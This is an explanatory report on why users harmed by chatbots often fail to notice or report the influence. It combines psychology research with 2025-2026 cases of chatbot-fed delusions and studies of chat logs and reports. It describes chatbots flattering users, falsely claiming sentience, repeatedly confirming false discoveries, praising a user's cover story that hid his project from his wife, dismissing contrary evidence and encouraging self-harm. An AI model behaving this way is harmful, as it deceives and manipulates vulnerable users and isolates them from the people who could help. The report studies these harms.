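# Why people influenced by chatbots often fail to notice or report it

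## What it takes to notice and report an influence on oneself

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for advice, company, writing and argument, and long use can change what they believe, how they judge others or how they spend their days. Here, an influence is any such change caused by chatbot use, whether or not anyone intended it. Much of what developers, doctors and the public learn about harmful influence comes from reports, either first-hand from the affected user or second-hand from a relative, partner, friend or other onlooker. Decades of research in psychology give reasons to doubt that users are the best witnesses, even though they were present for every conversation.

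In a hypothetical case, a woman quarrels with her brother over their mother's care and discusses it with a chatbot most evenings for two months. At first she thinks they have both behaved badly. The chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy, and its replies favour her side a little more each week. By the end she believes that her brother has always exploited her, and she no longer answers his calls. If asked whether the chatbot changed her mind about him, she might well say that it only helped her see him clearly.

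### From an influence to a report

For her case to be counted, she would have to notice that her view of her brother had changed, attribute the change at least partly to the chatbot, and regard it as unwelcome. She would then have to tell someone who would record it, such as the developer, a regulator, a researcher or a doctor. In this report, "recognition" means noticing the change and attributing it to the chatbot.

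Suppose that chatbots have harmed 1,000 people in this way. Of these, 300 notice a change, 150 of those trace it to the chatbot, 90 of those mind it, and 18 of those tell someone who keeps count. Now suppose that a new version of the chatbot works on people more gradually, so that only 150 notice a change. If the later rates stay the same, reports fall from 18 to nine, while the same 1,000 people suffer the same harm. Anyone who watched only the reports would conclude that the product had become safer. A simpler complaint form could instead make the product look more dangerous, by raising reports from 18 to 36 with no change in the harm.

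Users can therefore stay silent about an influence for several reasons, which are easy to confuse because no report exists in any of these cases. Some users have not noticed the influence. Others have noticed and approve of it, like a person who says a chatbot gave them the courage to leave a bad job. Some object to it but hide it because they are ashamed of having confided in a machine or believed it. Others cannot report it because they have died or are acutely ill. An easy, private way to complain might reach users who are ashamed, but it would not help those who haven't noticed the influence. When a user has died, investigators have to rely on chat logs and on people who knew the user.

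Cases where the person approves of the change are hard to judge, because the approval may be correct. The brother in the example may really have exploited his sister. Neither her approval nor an onlooker's dismay shows whether the change did her good.

### Remembering what one used to think

To notice a change of opinion, a person has to compare the present opinion with the earlier one. Unless someone wrote the earlier one down, the person has to rely on memory, which is a poor record of past opinions.

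In 1970, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell tested whether people remember their earlier attitude after it has changed. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the experiment in its review of what people can report about their own minds. Bem and McConnell used a standard method for shifting attitudes, in which students write an essay against their own view, believing they do so freely, and then tend to move towards the position they defended. They then asked the students what their attitude had been a week earlier, when the researchers had measured it. Control subjects remembered accurately, but the essay writers, whose attitudes had moved substantially, reported that they had always held their new view.

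Sleegers and colleagues later used the essay method in many laboratories to try to reproduce the effect of free choice on attitudes, but their results did not support the classic prediction. They discuss this attempt in *When replication fails* (2024). The result weakens the standard explanation of why the essay writers changed their attitudes. It matters less for whether people remember their old views after a change, and other researchers have shown the memory error with ordinary persuasion.

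In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman tested whether students would notice that a discussion had changed their opinions. They asked high school students for their views on 30 social issues, including busing children to racially integrate schools. One to two weeks later, they invited students to discuss busing in groups of three who all held the same view. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued the opposite side with prepared arguments. Students who had opposed busing became much less opposed, and most of those who had favoured it turned against it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers, warning that they would check them against the original forms. Control subjects remembered theirs well, but the persuaded students remembered their old opinions as close to their new ones. The original supporters even remembered being more opposed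 to busing than the original opponents remembered being. Many students said that the discussion had broadened their understanding or supported what they already thought, but none said that it had changed their position.

The invented sister's answer has the same form, and a more recent pair of experiments suggests how much of a change in belief people can miss. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, recorded students' beliefs about whether spanking is an effective form of discipline. Between six and eleven weeks later, the students read a one-sided text for or against it, stated their belief again and tried to recall their first answer. Wolfe and Williams aligned their nine-point scale so that low numbers meant a firm hold on the original view. Among the students whose text contradicted them, the average in the first experiment moved from 2.23 to 4.02,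 a change of 1.79 points. But these students recalled having started at 3.58, which implied a change of only 0.44 points, about a quarter of the real one. The second experiment gave almost the same figures. Ordinary forgetting accounts for part of the error, since students whose text supported their view also misremembered their first answer, but their error was 0.42 points, compared with 1.35 for the others.

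Wolfe and Williams draw on the psychologist Michael Ross's 1989 explanation that people rarely retrieve an old attitude from memory. Instead, they infer it from their present attitude by assuming that their views tend to stay the same.

The same bias appears outside the laboratory. In *From Primary to Presidency*, Grady and colleagues surveyed 602 US citizens three times around the 2016 presidential election and found that people's current feelings about the candidates strongly influenced how they remembered their past feelings. When asked whether their attitudes or memories had changed, the vast majority did not acknowledge that they might be misremembering, according to PsyPost's *2016 election study uncovers surprising unconscious memory shifts among voters* (2023).

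These results may not apply to chatbots. Wolfe and Williams chose spanking as a topic partly because they expected students without children to hold their views on it loosely, and people may keep better track of what they think about a brother than about school buses. Some changes also leave traces that are hard to miss, such as a resignation letter or a broken engagement, though gradual changes of judgement leave fewer.

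### Naming the cause

A person who notices a change still has to find its source. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and that they mostly explain themselves by relying on a theory about what usually causes what. In their best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the one they thought was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

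In another of their experiments, which comes closer to influence through language, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, should be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, yet they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. When the experimenters suggested that the words might have had an effect, about a third agreed that they probably had. Even then, the students' reports matched the actual effects poorly. For some words, nobody reported an influence that had occurred, while for others, the number of people who reported an influence was more than twice the number who had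 probably been affected.

People can also mistake an effect for its cause. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. The teacher was warm in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the cold version disliked the teacher's looks, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both. They said these features had made them dislike the teacher, when their dislike of the teacher had made them see the features as worse.

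On this account, people will name a cause correctly when it is conspicuous and seems likely to have the effect in question. A chatbot that argued hard for an unwelcome conclusion would be easy to identify as an influence. Sycophancy is probably harder to identify, because a reply that agrees with the user hardly seems like pressure, although none of these experiments tested this. Onlookers can misjudge causes too, so a relative may see clearly that someone has changed but guess the wrong reason. When Bibb Latané and John Darley described their bystander experiments to other people, those people wrongly predicted that the presence of others would not affect anyone's willingness to help.

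Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion has drawn criticism, some of which they conceded themselves. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and in several studies the hidden factor may have been only one of several causes, so subjects who named another may have been right. Early critics added that Nisbett and Wilson never properly defined the processes that people supposedly cannot access, and that a reanalysis of a related experiment showed that subjects did have some access. The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking case does not test introspection, because the position of the stockings influenced the decision without being part of the process of deciding. A shopper who overlooks it may therefore still know how they decided.

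This is a fair defence of introspection, but it does not show that users can reliably report harm from a chatbot. Such a report is a claim about a cause outside the person. Someone may describe every step of their own reasoning accurately and still not know that they would have reasoned differently without the chatbot.

People are also reluctant to see themselves as influenced. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The bias blind spot*, asked participants to rate how far they and the average American were subject to eight biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure. Participants rated themselves as less biased than others. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves as better than average read about the tendency to do so and still insisted that their self-ratings were accurate. The original samples were small, with between 24 and 91 people per study,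 but Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of the studies in preregistered experiments with a total of 969 people and again found a large gap between self and others, of about one standard deviation. For visible failings such as procrastination, the gap was about a third of that size. A user can therefore accept that chatbots sway people and sincerely believe that they are an exception. A general warning about chatbot influence may do little to change this.

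### Noticing without speaking

Experiments on "choice blindness" seem at first to show an even deeper failure to notice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants objected at the time in only 13% of the 354 swapped rounds, and in no more than 26% when later detections are included. Most explained the choice they had never made with as much confidence and detail as they gave for real ones. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) ran a similar experiment with jam and tea, and tasters detected no more than a third of the swaps.

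But a participant who does not object may still have noticed. Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a computerised choice-blindness experiment with photographs. They gave people five seconds to look at each result and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The 41 participants in the first experiment reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Later, when shown a sheet of all the pairs, they identified 84% of the swapped ones and rarely marked a pair that had not been swapped. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they did not report at the time. Ten participants had reported no swaps at all, and nine of them said they had taken the swaps to be part of the experiment. Other participants thought they had pressed the wrong key.

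The two sets of results differ partly because a good card trick is harder to catch than a wrong picture on a screen. Petter Johansson also told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the original study ruled out the possibility that participants were merely afraid to speak up. Even so, given the work by Grassi and colleagues, it is unsafe to assume that the 87% of swaps that passed without objection all went unnoticed.

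Trust in the person running the experiment also affects whether people object. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) staged a fake computer error halfway through the task and sent in an actor to fix it. On the next swapped face, 44% of participants objected if the actor had seemed incompetent, compared with 11% if the actor had seemed capable. The difference had faded by the last swap. The incompetent actor may have made people look harder or only made them more willing to complain, but in either case their silence depended partly on how reliable they thought the source was. Users who think a chatbot knows more than they do may be similarly reluctant to question it.

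### Insight and delusion

Illness also makes it harder to notice an influence. Psychiatrists use the word insight for a patient's awareness that their experiences or beliefs are part of an illness. Insight comes in degrees, and a patient can have one part of it without another. For example, they may agree that they are unwell and need treatment but remain certain that the neighbours are listening through the wall. Insight can also return as an episode passes, so some people can later describe a delusion that they could not question while they had it.

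A delusion is, roughly, a false belief that a person holds with great conviction and keeps despite strong evidence against it. People can hardly report their own delusion while they are fully convinced of it, because someone who sincerely says "this belief of mine is a delusion" has already begun to let go of it. They may tell the whole family about a discovery in physics or a conscious machine, but they will present it as news rather than as something that harmed them. First-hand reports of AI-associated delusion (a fixed false belief that arose or grew during chatbot use, with no claim that the chatbot was the sole cause) should therefore come mainly from people who have recovered or begun to doubt, as some users in the 2025 cases did.

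Given the definition of a delusion, we would expect people in the middle of one not to complain, whatever had fed the belief. We can therefore learn almost nothing about chatbots in particular from their silence.

### What would show that someone failed to notice

To show that someone failed to notice a change in themselves, researchers need to establish the change without relying on the person's word, and they need to ask the person about it directly. Establishing the change requires a baseline, meaning a record of what the person believed or did before exposure, or of what comparable unexposed people believe or do. If researchers don't ask, the person's silence could just as easily mean that they noticed the change and approved of it or were ashamed of it.

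Wolfe and Williams point out that people can answer "did your view change?" correctly only if they remember their earlier view, so they prefer to ask what that view was and compare the answer with the record. Patient questioning can also bring out more than a quick question. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues in which detection of swapped choices rose from 33% to 80% when interviewers helped participants go back over the moment of choosing. People who expect ridicule also have a reason to deny what they noticed.

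Goethals and Reckman meet this standard well, as do some experiments with AI writing tools. The original choice blindness study meets it less well, because it relied on participants to object unprompted at the moment of the swap. A low number of complaints to a chatbot company meets neither part of the standard.

For the woman who fell out with her brother, old messages to a friend might provide the baseline. If they showed that she once blamed both sides equally, and she now said she had always thought him exploitative, that would be good evidence that she had missed a change in herself. The messages would not show that the chatbot caused the change, since her brother may have behaved worse during those two months. To test whether chatbots cause such changes, researchers would have to compare many people in similar quarrels, ideally assigning them at random to talk the quarrel over with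 a chatbot or not.

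## How chatbot delusions came to light, and how some users recognised their own

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatric researcher at Aarhus University in Denmark, was one of the first people to warn that chatbots might feed delusions. He suspected the risk after trying ChatGPT himself, and published the idea in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in August 2023. He argued that a conversation with a chatbot feels like one with a real person even though the user knows otherwise, and that this contradiction might fuel delusions in people already inclined to psychosis. His examples were imaginary, such as a patient who thinks that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on them through the chatbot. According to PsyPost, there were no verified cases at the time.

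A professor of psychiatry at Aarhus University began to hear about real cases of chatbot delusions. He received numerous messages from users "and especially from their relatives", according to the university's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, and in August 2025 he published a second editorial, on the emerging cases. A user who is still convinced has no reason to write to a psychiatrist, so these messages don't show that relatives are better at noticing delusions.

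At least one user had spoken up before Østergaard did. In January 2023, a software engineer posting as blaked published *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI*, which described falling in love with a chatbot character over several days. The infatuation ended when the character, after a restart, began to boast about manipulating people. This wasn't a delusion, but the writer noticed the change in themselves, blamed the chatbot and described it publicly within about a week.

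### Emails, complaints and news stories

In March 2025, Sam Altman and other leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, received a wave of puzzling emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, call these emails one of the first signs of trouble. That same month, a mother complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that her son had suffered a "delusional breakdown" after ChatGPT told him to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents. Hers was one of seven complaints to the agency about chatbots and delusions or paranoia, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*.

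Some of the people who emailed Altman may have been in much the same state as that woman's son. If so, users contacted the company before the mother did, but only she described what was happening as harm.

Relatives were also the source of most early press coverage, which grew after OpenAI withdrew an unusually flattering update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025) drew on former wives, mothers, sisters and friends, some of whom shared screenshots of the conversations. One woman's sister, who had controlled her schizophrenia with medication for years, announced that ChatGPT had told her she did not have the illness. She stopped taking her medication and started calling the chatbot her best friend. The family expected to have to wait for a full psychotic episode before they could get her into care.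 A mother worried about her son said she had tried to contact OpenAI and got no reply, so reports from onlookers could also be lost.

In August 2025, Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said he had admitted 12 patients with psychosis that chatbots had partly made worse. Gold reported this for CNN in *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*. Joseph Pierre and colleagues later published a full account of a hospital case in *You're Not Crazy* (2025), about a woman who believed she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT.

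### The Human Line Project and the lawsuits

A relative of Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Canada, became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and was involuntarily hospitalised for three weeks. Brisson looked for help and found very little. He then searched Reddit for people describing similar experiences and asked them to fill in an online form. He told NPR for *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) that he wrote to about 25 people in the first week and about ten replied. Six of those replies involved a death or a stay in hospital.

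The Reddit conversation grew into a support group, the Human Line Project, with around 200 members. Some are recovering from their own delusions and others are relatives or friends. Brisson founded it with a few others, including Allan Brooks, a chatbot user, and a man known as Dex, whose marriage ended after his wife came to believe she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. The group also introduces members to researchers and journalists, so the same few people appear in newspapers, interviews and academic papers, and many of the published cases are not independent of one another.

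Bereaved families took their cases to court. In 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which offers role-playing chatbots, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, a Californian family sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine. In February 2026, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had drawn his son into a delusional world and coached him through suicide. The Observer's *AI Psychosis* (2026) counted at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases alleging wrongful death or serious psychiatric harm. These are allegations, and some, such as the Raine case, concern suicide rather than delusion.

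Brooks was one of the plaintiffs who sued OpenAI in November 2025, and he sued on his own behalf, so the Observer's description of them as seven families is not quite right.

### Did outsiders find the problem?

Relatives seem to have been the first sizeable group to describe chatbot delusions as harm. But the record exaggerates their part in discovering the problem, and it doesn't show that users noticed nothing. A reporter who wants a clear account of someone's breakdown will usually get a better one from a former wife than from a man who is still unwell, and users who have died cannot give one.

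Users also contacted the press themselves, though not always to complain. The New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill heard from people whom ChatGPT had advised to email her, according to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*. ChatGPT had described her as someone who might listen to "the truth behind this". Researchers later invited reports from anyone affected and received 95 usable accounts from users and 90 from onlookers, according to *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026).

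Onlookers also missed a lot. In the cases below, some saw that the person was ill but overlooked the chatbot, and others saw nothing wrong.

### Allan Brooks and the second chatbot

Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter in Toronto, had used ChatGPT for everyday questions for a couple of years. In May 2025, he asked it about pi. The conversation turned to the nature of mathematics, and over about three weeks he came to believe that he and the chatbot had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break encryption. He had doubts from the start. When he pointed out that he had never finished high school, ChatGPT replied that this gave him a unique perspective. At its urging, he contacted government agencies in the United States and Canada to warn them about the danger.

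Several accounts credit another chatbot with ending one man's delusion. Fortune (2025), citing The New York Times, wrote that he broke free with help from Google's Gemini, and Gold also describes this as the turning point. NPR agrees, but reports that his certainty had already "started to crack" when none of the officials he had contacted answered. He then took ChatGPT's claims to Gemini, which eventually replied that they were impossible. He went back to ChatGPT with this answer, and after a few attempts it conceded that none of it was real.

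The report about Gemini is accurate, but Brooks was already looking for a second opinion when Gemini answered him. All these accounts depend on Brooks for what he was thinking at the time. CNN reviewed the records of the conversations, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied them in full.

### Asking the same chatbot whether it is real

Much earlier, Brooks had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for what he called reality checks, and it reassured him more than fifty times that the discovery was real, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who summarised the case for a psychiatry podcast. He was being careful by ordinary standards, but his doubts did not protect him because he was checking with the same chatbot that had led him to the belief.

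A chatbot composes each reply from the conversation so far, and by then the chatbot had been treating the discovery as genuine for days. Developers also train chatbots partly on which answers people like, which makes them more likely to agree with users. A reassuring reply was therefore likely whether or not the mathematics worked. Brooks could not see this from inside the conversation, and each reply could seem like a test that his idea had passed.

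Some invented numbers show how much damage this can do. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that his theory is right. He assumes that the chatbot would always confirm a true theory but would confirm a false one only half the time, so each "yes" should double his odds. They start at 1 to 99, and after seven confirmations they are 128 to 99, so he now thinks the theory is more likely right than wrong. If the chatbot would have said yes to anything, he reasoned correctly from a false assumption, and the seven answers gave him no information, so his estimate should still be 1%.

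Even an honest answer from a chatbot may not change a user's mind. Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California, spent more than ten hours a day talking to ChatGPT for much of spring 2025. She told NPR, for *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), that ChatGPT had said she was 42,000 years old and would soon meet a soulmate from her past lives. She thought this was crazy at first and repeatedly asked whether it was real, but ChatGPT never backed down. It gave her a date and a place, and on 27 April she waited on a cold beach until after sunset, but nobody came. When she asked what had happened, ChatGPT replied in its ordinary style that it was sorry if it had led her to expect a real event. Moments later it returned to its earlier persona and said the soulmate was not ready yet, and Small went on believing.

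The chatbot then named a bookstore in Los Angeles, on 24 May at 3:14 p.m. She waited there too, and this time she stopped believing. She went back over her conversations to work out what had happened, and only later saw news stories about other people like her. She could test the chatbot's predictions by turning up, although it took two failures to change her mind. Brooks could not test his mathematics himself, and the officials' silence did not show that he was wrong, because they might just have been slow to reply.

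Consulting a second chatbot, as Brooks did with Gemini, is better than asking the first one again, because the second starts without the weeks of conversation that built up the story. But it is not a dependable check. Members of the Human Line have had disturbing experiences with Gemini and with Anthropic's Claude, and the Gavalas lawsuit is about Gemini. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, tested five chatbots with a simulated user who grew steadily more delusional, and described the results to The Observer. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro consistently validated the delusions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 responded safely, and did so more reliably as the conversation went on. Some models can therefore give a more useful reality check later in a long conversation, but a user in the middle of one can't easily tell whether their chatbot is one of them.

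### James and Jim

James, a father in upstate New York who works in technology, goes by his middle name in the press. For about nine weeks in 2025, he believed that ChatGPT was sentient and that he had to free it from OpenAI. He spent about $900 on a computer to house it in his basement. His wife had little chance of noticing, because he had told her he was building something like Amazon's Alexa. ChatGPT praised this cover story as "disarming" and said it bought them time. His friends knew he was excited about an AI project but did not know how far it had gone.

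He was still convinced when he came across the New York Times article about Brooks. He told CNN that he thought "Oh my God" about halfway through, and that by the end he knew he needed to talk to a professional. He then sent the article to his friends, so they heard about the problem from him.

The article helped James in a way that an argument about machine consciousness might not have. It described someone else's conversations and already named the chatbot as a cause, so he only had to notice the resemblance to his own. Unlike Goethals and Reckman's students, he did not have to remember what he used to believe. He had the article to read only because Brooks had recovered first and had been willing to embarrass himself in a newspaper.

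Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker from the west of England, started using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to look for ways to earn money from home. Within days he was talking to it for hours at a time, and by spring 2025 he was convinced that it was alive. He stopped sleeping and thought he was dying of a brain haemorrhage. His family took him to doctors and emergency departments, which sent him home each time. Meanwhile, his family encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. His sister told The Observer that they had not thought of the laptop as a possible cause.

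Jim says he suspected the chatbot, but when he tried to explain, he could not get the words out properly, and his family and doctors seemed to misunderstand him. In April he damaged a neighbour's property to force someone to assess him, and doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. They let him keep his devices, so he kept talking to Grok in hospital. It took months for anyone treating him to connect his condition with the chatbot.

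If Jim remembers correctly, he had identified a likely cause that everyone around him missed. But he told the story after recovering, and hindsight may have made his suspicion seem stronger than it was. Even after leaving hospital, he wondered whether the episode was a freak result of his own troubled history, which included post-traumatic stress disorder and a brief heroin addiction but no earlier psychosis. Some months later he came across an article about Brisson's group and spoke to Brisson, who knew of hundreds of similar cases. Jim told the mental health worker supporting his recovery, who agreed that his experience fitted the pattern. Unlike James, who stopped believing his delusion because of a news story, Jim had already stopped believing his when he read the article, which helped him settle on an explanation and get a professional to accept it.

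### Nineteen users' chat logs

All four told their stories from memory, after they knew how those stories ended. Chat logs are better evidence of what happened, because nobody can revise them in hindsight. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026) analysed the logs of 19 people, which contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers used an open survey, journalists and the Human Line to recruit people who said that chatbot use had harmed them. Family members supplied some of the logs. One of the users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

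The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be conscious. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to apply the codes to every message.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and 37.5% attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas. In 21.2%, the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%.

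These figures come from 19 severe cases, so we can't use them to estimate how common such conversations are. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, which is why it appears in all 19. They had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, and the correlation between romantic messages and long conversations does not establish which caused the other. Two people also account for nearly half of all the messages.

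The automated coding probably overstates some of the rates. In a check of 280 randomly chosen messages, ten for each code, the model marked 49 as matches, while a majority of human raters marked 25. Both marked 19 of the same messages as matches. The human raters also often disagreed with one another. Moore and colleagues advise using the tool only for broad statistics or to pick out messages for a person to read.

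Where the model was known, 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. But *DelusionEval* (2026) had newer chatbots continue conversations from 18 users who had reported chatbot delusions, and found that the newer chatbots still behaved in ways typical of delusional conversations.

The logs could also show how often users doubted what they were reading, but none of the 28 codes records this. One code does cover the chatbot dismissing evidence against a belief, and one user's log contains a clear example. The user showed the chatbot articles and objections from people they knew, which contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had uncovered something that others wanted to suppress.

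A companion study, *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026), interviewed nine people who said they had been through such an episode, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. Moore and colleagues write that many of the people in their own study also gave interviews, and that these accounts matched the logs, which suggests that people remembered at least the outline of events correctly. Yang and colleagues found that people often began with practical tasks and came to treat the chatbot as an authority. Some had contacted outsiders or pursued patents. A poster on the same interviews also reports that users rejected the concerns of people around them, including their families, so at least some relatives had noticed in time but were not believed. One interviewee had tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the episode.

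Yang and colleagues recruited their interviewees from an online community for people with experience of chatbot delusions, so users who still believed their delusions are probably missing from the sample.

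## Reports from users and from relatives compared

The Human Line Project, the support group that Brisson helped found, had two forms on its website, one for people who said a chatbot had harmed them and one for people reporting harm to someone they knew. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatric researcher at King's College London, and colleagues analysed the answers to both in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*.

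The reports arrived between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026. The group removed names and contact details before passing the reports on, so the researchers could not ask follow-up questions. They discarded duplicates, empty forms and accounts with too little detail, which left 95 of the 137 first-hand reports and 90 of the 100 second-hand ones. Parents, siblings and other first-degree relatives wrote 40 of the second-hand reports, and partners wrote 27. The rest came from friends, former partners, in-laws and others.

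Pairs of clinicians read the reports and coded each feature, such as delusions or job loss, as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. Morrin settled their disagreements. The published rates count only features coded "present", meaning that the report clearly described them. The true rates could be higher, because people leave things out when nobody asks about them.

The clinicians often disagreed about whether a report described a delusion. They gave the same code in 70.8% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that the clinicians would have agreed in about 39% of cases by chance. They agreed slightly more on loss of insight (kappa 0.58) and less on whether the chatbot had encouraged harm (kappa 0.44). The clinicians could usually have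 told from the wording whether the affected person had written the report, which may have influenced their judgement.

Brisson is one of the authors, and Morrin and another author have OpenAI funding for separate research. The team therefore has ties to both the support group and the company whose chatbot appears in 68% of the reports.

| | Users' reports (95) | Onlookers' reports (90) | Related questions on the forms |
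|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | None on either form |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | In both checklists of harms, plus a separate question for onlookers |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% | "Divorce" in both checklists |
| Compulsive use | 21.1% | 4.4% | "Addictions" in both checklists |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% | Only users had a question about how the chatbot responded |

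Onlookers wrote more often about people who had lost insight, withdrawn and fallen out with those around them. Users wrote more often about being unable to stop using the chatbot and about what it had said.

Users and onlookers differed in the same way when describing the chatbot use. Onlookers were about twice as likely as users to report intensive use (31.1% against 14.7%), meaning use for most of the person's waking hours or in repeated sessions of at least eight hours or overnight. But users were almost five times as likely to report compulsive use, which Morrin and colleagues defined as impaired control combined with either neglect of other activities or continued use despite known harm. A wife may see her husband still typing at four in the morning without knowing that he has tried to stop.

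Users could recognize their delusions, at least in retrospect. The clinicians found delusions in 48.4% of first-hand reports and 62.2% of second-hand reports, a much smaller gap than the one for insight. Twenty-one users described having lost insight, which would have been hard to do without regaining some of it.

### Different questions

The wording of the forms probably explains some of these gaps. Users and onlookers could both tick "Isolation" in a checklist of harms, but onlookers were also asked separately whether the person had isolated themselves or stopped engaging in real-world relationships. That extra question probably raised the onlookers' figure for isolation, and perhaps their figure for relationship breakdown too.

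The figures for belief in AI consciousness, which appears in 45.6% of onlookers' reports and 16.8% of users', have a similar problem because the two groups were asked different questions. Onlookers were asked whether the person had said that the AI was conscious, alive or a real person. Users were asked whether the chatbot had claimed such things about itself, and 29.5% of their reports described it claiming to be conscious or sentient.

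Twenty users but only one onlooker described a chatbot encouraging harm. The onlookers' form didn't ask what the chatbot had said, which made onlookers less likely to report harmful advice, so we can't conclude that relatives overlook dangerous replies. Some onlookers evidently knew what was in the conversations, since 25.6% mentioned without prompting that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs, compared with 37.9% of users.

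Differences between the forms explain less of the gaps between users' and onlookers' reports of lost insight and compulsive use. Neither form had a question about insight, and both checklists included "Addictions". These two gaps are therefore the survey's best evidence that users and onlookers notice different things. The wording may still have had some effect. Onlookers had to describe how the person's behaviour or emotions had changed, which might have led them to mention lost insight. Users had to describe their emotional connection with the AI, which might have led them to mention compulsion.

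### Different people

The people in the two sets of reports also differed in age and in which chatbots they used. Their median age was 30 in the first-hand reports and 38 in the second-hand ones. Twelve people in the first-hand reports were under 18, compared with one in the second-hand reports, and thirteen had been using Character.AI, compared with two.

Morrin and colleagues suggest that onlookers may have written about more severe or conspicuous cases. Onlookers reported 11 divorces, five losses of child custody and four deaths by suicide. Users reported no divorces or custody losses, and they could not report their own deaths. But hospital admission was about equally common, at 20.0% in users' reports and 22.2% in onlookers', and each group reported eight involuntary admissions. Both checklists included hospitalisation, so this comparison is fairer than most. The people onlookers described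 may not have been much more ill than the users. Their families may have suffered more, which would give relatives a reason to write.

Selection alone could produce the gap in insight, even if users and relatives could see the same things. Imagine that chatbots harm 200 people, of whom 120 lose insight and 80 do not. If relatives are equally likely to report every case, 60% of their reports will describe lost insight. But people who have lost insight rarely report harm to themselves. If only 12 of those 120 ever do, along with 40 of the other 80, lost insight will appear in 12 of the 52 users' reports, or 23%. Both percentages are close to the real ones, even though the example assumes that users remember perfectly and relatives report accurately.

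Everyone who filled in either form had already connected the harm with a chatbot. Jim's family, who encouraged him to use his laptop, would have had no reason to look for the form while he was ill. The survey therefore can't show what proportion of users recognise an influence, or whether relatives recognise it more often.

Some people may have learned how such stories usually go before they wrote their own. In the group's early days, members spent a lot of time studying transcripts and learning how language models work, according to Michigan Public (2026). This could make users and relatives better at describing what happened, but it could also make their accounts more alike than their experiences were.

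### What other people judge better

Research on personality offers some help in deciding when to believe a person's own report and when to believe someone else's. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, predicted that people would judge their own inner traits, such as anxiety, better than others do, and that others would better judge traits that are flattering or embarrassing to have, such as intelligence. In the study, 165 participants rated themselves, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each participant.

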